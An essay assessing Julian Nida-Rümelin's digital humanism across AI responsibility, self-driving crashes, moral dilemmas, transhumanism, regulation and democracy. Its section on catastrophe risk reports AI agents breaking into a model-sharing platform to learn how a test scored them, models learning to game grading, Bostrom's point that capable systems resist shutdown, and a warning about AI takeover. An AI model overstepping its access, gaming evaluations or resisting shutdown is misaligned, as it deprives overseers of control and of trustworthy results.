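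Nida-Rümelin has a better objection. In bidt's 2023 interview he says that only humans bear responsibility. A robot could pay only what somebody had put into its account, so a manufacturer could limit its own liability by making the robot liable for the damage. The insurance customer whose account the software kept debiting already had a smaller version of this problem, with nobody to hold responsible. More than 150 experts raised similar concerns in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. Nida-Rümelin's side won on this point, and deserved to. The objection would hold even if the robot were conscious, because the manufacturer could still shift liability onto it.

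It is harder to say *which* humans are responsible. Klaus Staudacher argues in the same interview that a spam filter never decides anything, because people set its criteria when they programmed and trained it. This argument works for spam filters, but critics see a "responsibility gap" with more complex systems. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* explains that several philosophers worry about automated systems that nobody can fully control or predict. Blaming engineers for what they could not have foreseen seems unfair, and there may be no one else to blame.

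### Who should answer for a crash

Before he wrote the book, Nida-Rümelin worked in detail on one such case, crashes of self-driving cars. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) assume that these cars will be safer than the average driver but will still crash. The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold liable, but full liability might stop companies from developing the cars, and full protection from liability would remove a reason to make them safer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think the state has a strong moral reason to design liability rules that help the technology develop. They quote a figure of 32,000 road deaths a year in the United States, so even a 5% reduction would save 1,600 people a year.

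The philosopher Patrick Lin had objected that such savings trade some lives for others. If self-driving cars halved those deaths, they might save 20,000 people and kill 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that we should judge the decision by the risks people face when it is made. If everyone's risk falls, the cars are in everyone's interest, including that of people who later die in them. The same is true of seat belts, which occasionally trap someone. They add the condition that no identifiable group may face a higher risk than before.

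Another option is to make the person in the car responsible for watching the road and stepping in. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this as long as it prevents accidents. But German drivers had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, and few people could stay alert for emergencies even rarer than that. If people typically can't intervene in time, a state that blames them for a death is lying about them, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin regard as a form of defamation. The worry was realistic. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, and the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

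Alexander Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin separate paying for crashes from being blamed for them. They argue that everyone who uses a self-driving car takes part in a practice that puts others at risk, that each user contributes much the same risk, and that luck determines who crashes. They therefore propose that all users share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps according to distance driven. This is a sensible way to compensate victims, but it leaves nobody to blame for many deaths, which fits uneasily with digital humanism's emphasis on personal responsibility.

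The later book is much less enthusiastic about driverless cars. It claims that assistance systems, which support a human driver, could deliver all the safety benefits, but gives no evidence. An emergency brake helps an attentive driver more than one who is drunk or asleep. Driverless cars would replace drunk and tired drivers too.

### Setting one life against another

The book's main reason for the change is how a driverless car would choose whom to hit. Engineers often program a system to maximise expected value. For each possible act A, the system multiplies the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and adds up the results:

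EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The procedure then picks the act with the highest total. If the values measure welfare, this is utilitarianism, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object to the procedure whatever the values measure. They defend a principle of *non-comparability*, under which nobody may offset one person's life or basic rights against another's. Doctors, for example, must do all they can for a badly injured motorcyclist, even if his organs would save several patients, and a judge may not convict an innocent person to deter crime. The principle comes from John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the "separateness of persons". A person may accept a loss today for their own gain tomorrow, but someone else's gain does not make up for that person's loss.

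The book applies this to a scene in *I, Robot*. Two cars are sinking in a river, one with the detective Spooner inside and the other with a girl called Sarah. A robot can reach only one of them. It calculates that Spooner has a 45% chance of surviving and Sarah 11%, and it saves Spooner. With each life valued at 1, the expected values are 0.45 and 0.11. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that "human beings do not optimize", and they side with Spooner, who thinks a human would have tried to save Sarah.

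But a ban on sacrificing people does not forbid saving the person more likely to survive. The motorcyclist's death would be the means of saving the others, whereas Sarah's death does not help Spooner, who would be just as safe if she had never been there. Both have the same claim to rescue, but the robot can save only one, and choosing by their chances doesn't rank his life above hers. The practice is hardly alien to a humane society, since in March 2020 German medical societies advised doctors who ran short of intensive-care beds to choose patients by their prospects of survival.

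Nida-Rümelin's reply to Lin supports the robot's choice. Suppose that two people know they will be in those cars but not who will be in which. If the robot always saves the likelier survivor, each has a 22.5% chance of living, which is half of 45%. If it tosses a coin, each has a 14% chance, and if it always saves the weaker one, each has 5.5%. Judged by the risks beforehand, both should want it to save the likelier survivor. The best objection comes from the condition that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin attached. Small children and frail people can often tell in advance that they will have the worse odds, so the rule would put an identifiable group at a lasting disadvantage. That is a reason to hesitate over the rule, but it doesn't depend on a ban on comparing lives.

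The robot did make a mistake that the book doesn't identify, which was to ignore Spooner when he shouted at it to save the girl. Chapter 8 says that a request is in itself a reason to act, and chapter 6 says that people may give up their own advantage for someone else, as Spooner did when he gave up his claim to rescue. A programmer could have fixed the mistake by adding one more rule.

The book's other traffic case is more convincing. Six people walk into the road without looking, and a driverless car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its passenger or a pedestrian on the pavement. A program that minimised injuries would swerve. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld find it unfair to make an innocent person suffer for the carelessness of others, especially by design. This seems right for the pedestrian, but carelessness isn't the main reason, since the car still shouldn't mount the pavement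 if someone had pushed the six into the road. It is less clear that the car should protect its passenger at the expense of six people on foot, because on Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's account, people who use such cars impose a risk on others and should bear its costs. There is also a problem with incentives, because if cars aimed for the best-protected vehicle in an unavoidable crash, buyers would have a reason to choose a less safe car.

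German law treats the pedestrian much as the book does. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* gives the example of a driver whose full school bus is about to hit a deadly obstacle. The driver is not justified in running over a pedestrian on the pavement instead, but a court may excuse the act because of the driver's terrible position. A programmer who writes the same manoeuvre into a car's software months ahead is not in that position and could hardly claim the excuse.

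Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which heard Nida-Rümelin as an outside expert in January 2017, published twenty rules that June. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and bars those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. These prohibitions match Nida-Rümelin's position, but the rule adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. That addition is compatible with the prohibitions if the commission was thinking of risks spread over everyone in advance, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin did in their reply to Lin. The book treats any such calculation with suspicion, and the commission's position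 is more defensible here.

### Moral dilemmas and computability

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think a better rule would not solve the problem, because moral reasons are of many kinds. They include reasons to do what people ask of us, to keep our commitments, to look after our own children or pupils, and to treat everyone with equal respect. These reasons can conflict, as when a teacher in a burning school has to choose between her class and her own child next door. Neither utilitarianism nor Kant's test of whether everyone could follow one's maxim can handle all of these reasons, and they conclude that no algorithm can either.

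Moral dilemmas are its clearest example. If one daughter has a high fever, a parent can break a promise to take the other to the cinema, and the promise no longer binds. In a real dilemma, both obligations persist and the person is guilty whatever they do. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp officer makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. Utilitarians deny that such dilemmas exist, since one option has the higher expected value or else the two are equal and a coin will do. The book's argument then runs as follows:

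1. In a moral dilemma, conflicting obligations persist and no option is free of guilt.
2. Computers are Turing machines, which deliver unambiguous results.
3. So computers cannot be a model of practical reason.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because even a simple program can report a conflict unambiguously. It could list the obligations that each option would break, check whether any outranks the rest, and print "both bind, neither prevails" when none does. If the program also has to act, it must pick one option, but so must Sophie, who saves her son. A question is non-computable when it has correct answers that no algorithm can find in every case. A dilemma has no correct answer to find, so it isn't evidence of what algorithms can or can't do.

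The argument also assumes that a program must be utilitarian, but programmers can write absolute prohibitions and let the system compare only the options these allow. They can also train a system on many human judgements without giving it a moral theory. The book mentions this approach and replies that a car built this way would still not be a moral agent. Even if that is true, the software might still match human judgements. The commission was more careful and stated in its rule 8 that nobody can program decisions between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question, but the same is true of such decisions when human drivers make them.

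A machine making the choice in *Sophie's Choice* would feel no guilt. Sophie cannot forgive herself and eventually takes her own life, and nobody expects that of a robot. This is a good reason to want a person to answer for grave decisions, but it depends on feeling and responsibility, not on computability.

### Misselhorn, Noller and Gabriel

Some German philosophers reject Nida-Rümelin's choice between a person who judges and a tool that only simulates judgement. Catrin Misselhorn thinks engineers can give machines the ability to make moral decisions and act on them "in a functional sense". Noller (2022) quotes this phrase in *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* and explains that Misselhorn doesn't think AI can reproduce consciousness or free will. In one of her examples, a patient refuses to take a medicine, and a care robot has to remind the patient again, call someone or accept the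 refusal. Each of these is a moral choice whether or not the robot feels anything, and its designers must decide what it should do even if it lacks moral judgement. Misselhorn nevertheless holds that machines should never decide over human life and death, and that people must keep responsibility in a substantial sense. She reaches Nida-Rümelin's main practical conclusions without his claim that moral judgement can't be programmed.

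Like Misselhorn, Noller wants a middle way between simulation and duplication, but he thinks she is wrong to look for it inside individual machines. He describes AI as a set of functions embedded in everyday life, which depend on people to set their goals and supply their data. Following Kant, he distinguishes *determining* judgement, which applies a given rule to a case, from *reflective* judgement, which finds the rule that fits a new case. He grants AI only the first. This is more precise than the book's blanket denial and easier to test. Language models can already suggest a principle that fits a set of unfamiliar cases, so Noller would have to explain why that doesn't count as finding a rule. His account also makes responsibility harder to assign, because when a function depends on millions of users, it isn't obvious who should answer for it.

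Markus Gabriel, a philosopher in Bonn, goes furthest. In a newspaper extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* (Ethical Intelligence), Gabriel (2026) says that philosophers who keep trying to draw limits AI will never cross are uttering desperate incantations. He argues that ethics begins with learning to express our feelings, because only then can we tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. In his view, people reveal far more in language than they realise, and chatbots "know" us better than any therapist because they find the patterns in it. He therefore thinks we can and should build systems that improve us morally.

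Gabriel puts "know" in quotation marks and says that AI takes no part in the bodily side of human relationships, which it can only simulate. DLD's *The New Ethics of AI*, the summary of a talk he gave in 2024, allows that AI may not be truly intelligent in the way humans are. So he could accept much of what Nida-Rümelin says about simulation and still disagree about what it rules out. A thermometer measures heat without feeling it, and a system without feelings might similarly detect that someone is angry before that person notices.

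Gabriel's argument is weakest where it moves from AI systems recognising what people feel to AI systems making people morally better. In *Ex Machina*, Ava reads Caleb's feelings perfectly and uses them to escape. Gabriel himself says that chatbots keep offering to continue the conversation so that users don't turn away, which a good moral adviser would not do. He hopes that "ethical capitalism" will give companies a reason to build better ones, but in the extract he gives no evidence that any system has yet improved anyone's conduct.

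Experiments so far give him partial support. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly above that of the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist. But in a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. Readers' judgements moved towards whichever answer they saw, and most of them said that they would have judged the same way without it. Digital humanism is compatible with an adviser that gives people reasons to weigh. But these readers did not notice how far the advice had moved them, and an adviser that persuades people in this way takes over part of their authorship, which it was supposed to extend.

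## Transhumanism, existential risk and regulation

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and perhaps death. In chapter 19 of their 2018 book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe transhumanism as a humanism that no longer accepts any limits, and they reject it for that reason.

### From improving people to leaving them behind

Their argument goes roughly like this:

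1. Humanists want to improve the conditions in which people author their own lives.
2. They accept that human nature limits how far this can go, and mortality is one of the limits.
3. Transhumanists share the aim but treat every natural limit as open to redesign.
4. A project of improvement that respects no limit ends by replacing the people it set out to help.

On the humanist side, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld cite Aristotle's advice to keep to the mean between extremes, and Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who praised human creativity in the fifteenth century. They treat Nietzsche's *Übermensch* as a forerunner of transhumanism. Pico is an awkward example for them, though. In his oration on human dignity, God tells Adam that he has no fixed nature and may shape himself as he likes, and transhumanists claim Pico as one of their own.

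The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that glasses, hearing aids and artificial legs already make some people cyborgs of a kind, and they welcome robotic bodies that would let paralysed people walk. So they need to say which limits people should keep. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for such cases in 2006. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some human quantity, such as lifespan, should say whether it would be good to reduce it. If not, they should explain why the present value is best. Life expectancy at birth in Germany was under 40 in the 1870s and is now about 81, and few humanists would say the earlier figure was right. People with more healthy years also have more time to shape their lives, so Nida-Rümelin's own ideal of authorship counts in favour of longer lives.

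Authorship does give him a good objection to some enhancements. In the 2014 film *RoboCop*, a company rebuilds an injured policeman, Alex, as a cyborg. Alex is slow in combat because he considers whether he ought to shoot, so an engineer fits a visor that takes over his actions and a chip that makes him believe he is still deciding. The trouble is that Alex no longer acts on his own reasons and a company controls what he does, not that he has crossed a natural limit. Something milder has already happened to real patients. The American firm Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete devices in their eyes.

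The chapter's other objections are weaker. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld cite the Stanford prison experiment of 1971 to suggest that a strong robotic body might tempt a soldier to cruelty, but Thibault Le Texier showed in 2019 that the experimenters had coached the guards. They also follow Freud in calling the wish for immortality regressive and narcissistic, but a wish can be childish and still worth pursuing, as they admit about the wish to fly.

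### Uploading a mind

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss the Alcor foundation, which preserves the brains of dead people in the hope that someone will one day revive them in a cloned or artificial body. Mind uploading would instead scan a brain in such detail that a computer could run a working copy. Their book does not discuss uploading separately, but Nida-Rümelin's distinction between simulation and realisation suggests an objection. The copy would speak and act as the person would have, but it would only simulate their thoughts. On this view, if the scan destroyed the brain, the person would be dead even if the copy kept running.

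Transhumanists can reply with an argument from David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons are left. The person's behaviour never changes. If experience disappears along the way, it either vanishes when a single neuron is replaced or fades while the person, thinking clearly, sincerely reports that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the chips would support experience too. If experience depends on organisation rather than material, software with the same organisation should also support it.

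Nida-Rümelin could answer that these sincere reports are only more behaviour. But chapter 20 of the book makes it hard for him to reject uploading in principle. In it, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld consider emergentism, the view that higher-level properties such as feelings are compatible with physical laws but not reducible to them. On this view, they write, one cannot rule out that software will one day have mental states, and no argument in principle shows that only biological matter can have feelings. They deny only that today's systems have mental states. This position is far more cautious than the one in their chapter on why AIs can't think.

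A strong practical objection remains. Nobody knows how to check whether a copy feels anything, so people who let a scanner destroy their brains would be risking their lives on the assumption that it does. Even a conscious copy might not be the same person. If technicians ran two copies, both would claim to be the original, but at most one could be right.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld distinguish digital humanism from the views of "apocalyptics", because it trusts human reason, and from those of "euphorics", because it respects the limits of digital technology. They mention the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bostrom, who warn about AI, together with the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse*, and describe the fear as one of robots turning against humanity. They also cite the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who feared that an arms race could produce superintelligent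 software that spreads like a virus.

That description leaves out Bostrom's main argument. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a very capable system could do enormous damage pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it isn't hostile. *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* (Mannino, Metzinger and colleagues, 2015) adds that risks on this scale deserve serious attention even if they are improbable.

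Nida-Rümelin probably came closest to a public answer on 20 March 2023, when the German Ethics Council presented a report on humans and machines. The council's chair, Alena Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, asked whether machine intelligence could equal human intelligence and whether future machines could act with full intentions. She said the short answer was no and left the longer one to Nida-Rümelin, who argued that human reason is inseparable from having a body.

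Two days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules under outside supervision (Spies, 2023, *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*). In May 2024, London Speaker Bureau listed the need for a moratorium among its questions to Nida-Rümelin, but its summary of the interview does not give his answer. The afterword of the 2018 book suggests opposition to a moratorium, saying that digital humanism "does not want to put the brakes on technological progress".

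If machines have no intentions, they will not *want* to harm us, but they could still cause a catastrophe, as the book's own readings of films show. In *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI has robots confine people to their homes and shoot those who fight back, because it calculates that this will protect humanity. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that VIKI is only a software system and cannot think morally. They think the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* has no mind either, and that it refuses to let an astronaut back into the spaceship because its program is to complete the mission, "and that's all". A machine can also be powerful without understanding what it does. They say that Deep Blue beat excellent chess players without knowing the rules of chess.

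The chapter on HAL ends with a warning that we will unleash hell on earth the day we give software the power to decide over life and death. Software can also acquire power that nobody meant to give it. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how a test scored them.

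Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's report that month, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. None of this requires a machine to have intentions in Nida-Rümelin's sense. He could fairly object that three years is a guess and that one break-in doesn't make a takeover likely, but those objections concern evidence, and his philosophy of mind wouldn't support them. His latest dated statement, in a radio discussion that bidt announced for 3 April 2025, also predates these events.

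### What his risk ethics implies

Nida-Rümelin's theory of risk bears directly on such warnings. In *Risikoethik* (2012), written with Benjamin Rath and Johann Schulenburg, he rejects the usual method of adding up everyone's expected benefits and harms. Individual rights limit the risks that people may impose on others, and those exposed must be able to agree. Nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to consent to every trip, so the agreement has to concern shared rules rather than single acts. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin applied a similar idea to self-driving cars, requiring that no identifiable group face a higher risk than before.

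The 2018 book doesn't apply this theory to advanced AI, but it could easily be applied. Let *b* be the amount by which a technology lowers a person's risk of death, and *r* the amount by which it raises that risk. On a cost-benefit calculation, the technology is acceptable if the sum of *b* over all people is greater than the sum of *r*. The condition for self-driving cars is that *b* must be at least as large as *r* for every identifiable group.

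Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people but will otherwise bring medical advances that save 10 million lives. The expected loss of 8 million lives is smaller than the expected gain, so the calculation would justify the system. But healthy twenty-year-olds gain little from the medicine. If it lowers their risk of death by 0.2 in 1,000, their overall risk still rises by 0.8 in 1,000. Because they are an identifiable group left worse off, Nida-Rümelin's condition would forbid the system unless they had agreed to the risk.

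His risk ethics therefore supports more precaution about AI than his public tone suggests. He has been cautious about war. The Parmenides Foundation's *Julian Nida-Rümelin: „Die Vision für nach dem Krieg fehlt“*, an interview about fear and the nuclear threat, introduces him as a co-signatory of Alice Schwarzer's open letter. In April 2022 that letter urged Chancellor Olaf Scholz not to send heavy weapons to Ukraine, partly because of the danger of a third world war. Nobody could reliably quantify that danger either. He might reply that a risk must be more than conceivable before it can justify restricting anyone. That is true, since otherwise any imagined danger could block an action, but he then needs evidence that the risk from AI is negligible.

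### The Ethics Council's test

The Council's report, *Mensch und Maschine* (Human and Machine), runs to about 300 pages and goes back to a request in October 2020 from Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag. A press release by the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023), as the Council is called in German, describes Nida-Rümelin as its deputy chair and as deputy spokesman of the working group. The group's spokeswoman was Judith Simon, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's newsletter. It was a joint report, but its central question is recognisably his: does a use of AI extend or diminish human authorship and the conditions for responsible action? The Council applied this test to four fields:

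| Field | Where AI can help | What the Council wants to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Research with large databases, diagnosis of breast and prostate cancer | Doctors losing their skills, or software replacing them completely |
| Schools | Teaching adapted to each pupil, practice in vocabulary and arithmetic | Surveillance of pupils, damage to their relationship with teachers |
| Public communication | Easier access to information and to other people's views | A narrower range of opinions, private companies deciding what to delete |
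| Public administration | More efficient and possibly better decisions | Old injustices built into seemingly neutral software |

The test is most useful when it makes people ask whose authorship is at stake. At the press conference, Simon said that more options for some people can mean fewer for others, and gave the example of software that predicts a 99% chance that someone will commit a crime. Officials can never know whether the person in front of them is in the other 1%. The test does not depend on whether machines have minds, so people who reject Nida-Rümelin's arguments about thinking can still use it.

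The Council's second rule, that AI must not replace people, is harder to apply. Nida-Rümelin said that software may replace teachers for vocabulary practice, so some replacement is acceptable. In medicine, the Council said that completely replacing doctors endangers patients and that even an acute staff shortage does not justify it. But for a patient who cannot get an appointment, the alternative to the software may be no treatment. If the software is good enough, it extends that patient's options, and the two rules conflict.

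### The right to reach a person, and Europe's path

In chapter 7 of the 2018 book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call for a basic human right to speak to a real person. They also want companies to tell customers whether they are dealing with a person or with software, and to label letters written by software. They think this requires legislation because the big technology companies are too dominant for competition to change their behaviour. Klaus Staudacher repeated both demands around May 2024 and added that people should be able to do without digital services where an alternative is possible.

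EU law already covers part of this. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to human intervention in many cases where software alone makes a decision with serious effects. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. But the right should be to reach someone with the authority to stop the process, because a person who can't change anything can do little to help. The insurance customer in the book had spoken to people who agreed that the contract was a mistake, but the software kept sending notices and legal threats until someone intervened.

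Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld wrote in 2022 that some EU documents pointed towards a "human-centered" alternative to the American and Chinese models, but that nobody yet had a clear idea of it. They did not discuss the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed the year before. In March 2023, Nida-Rümelin suggested one concrete element when he asked whether democracy needs an alternative communication infrastructure under public responsibility. Around May 2024, he described a bidt project in Germany, led by him and Alexander Pretschner, that tries to influence technology before it reaches the market by building ethical deliberation into software development.

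### Work and basic income

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld were sceptical in 2018 about forecasts of mass unemployment, such as Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that software could replace 47% of American jobs. They argue that total employment falls only if productivity grows faster than output:

hours of work needed = output ÷ output per hour

If productivity doubles in ten years while output grows by 50%, the economy needs only 75% of the original hours (1.5 ÷ 2). That means either 25% additional unemployment or a working week shorter by a quarter. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld said the shorter week would be compatible with a 25% rise in real income. In fact, income could rise by 50% if workers kept their share of output. They thought this scenario unlikely because digitalisation had so far done little for productivity.

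The arithmetic is right, but slow growth up to 2018 is poor evidence about much more capable systems. They also expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as happened when machines drove people out of farming. That worked because people could still do many things that machines couldn't. If weak AI is true, software could in principle do the new jobs too, so Nida-Rümelin's economic optimism depends partly on his rejection of weak AI.

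Even if jobs did disappear, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would oppose an unconditional basic income. They fear high taxes and a society divided between people who work and people who have given up trying, and they prefer shorter hours, lifelong learning and sabbaticals. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends an unconditional basic income in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). Nida-Rümelin's opposition is odd for a philosopher of authorship, because such an income would let people decide for themselves how much to work. In a German trial, 122 people received 1,200 euros a month for three years, and researchers reported in 2025 that they had worked about as much as a comparison group. The recipients knew that the money would stop, so the trial doesn't settle what a permanent income would do, but it doesn't support the fear that people would withdraw from work.

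### Liquid democracy and the public sphere

In a liquid democracy, citizens can vote online on each issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argued in 2018 that this cannot replace parliament, and they rely on three results about voting. The oldest is the Marquis de Condorcet's paradox of 1785. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three proposals as follows:

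| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | X | Z | Y |
| **Second choice** | Y | X | Z |
| **Third choice** | Z | Y | X |

A and B together prefer X to Y, B and C prefer Z to X, and A and C prefer Y to Z. Each proposal loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking meets four modest conditions:

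- No single voter dictates the result.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y does not depend on what people think of Z.
- Voters may have any preferences they like.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later showed that voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. The book says this affects every method of collective decision, but the theorem does not apply to dictatorship or to votes between only two options.

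These theorems apply to parliaments as well as websites, and the book's example of Condorcet's paradox is a parliament with three factions. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reply that a governing coalition normally leaves only one proposal with a chance of a majority. This hides the cycle but doesn't remove it, because a different coalition would have produced a different winner. Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the theorems, is that politicians have to give reasons in public and can be caught voting against them, whereas nobody can hold thousands of people to account for a mouse click. This is a stronger objection to secret online voting than to liquid democracy, since delegates could be required to vote openly.

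In 2018, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld were fairly hopeful about online communication. In chapter 13, they argue that communication depends on truthfulness, trust and reliability, and that lies work only as long as most people are honest. They give Wikipedia as an example of strangers who keep to these rules. By March 2023, Nida-Rümelin was more worried. At the press conference, he said that platforms earn money by holding users' attention and thereby encourage polarisation and coarser debate, though he added that researchers disagree about how far this endangers democracy. The later view is more realistic. If lies depend on general honesty, it follows only that not everyone can lie all the time, and public debate can go badly wrong long before everyone does.

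Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want digital tools to supplement parliament, for instance by involving more citizens in debate. The German district of Friesland tried liquid democracy in 2012 and gave it up four years later because too few people used it. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld suspect that citizens sensed the loss of rationality it would bring. They offer no evidence for this, and it is at least as likely that most people in Friesland were not interested enough to take part.
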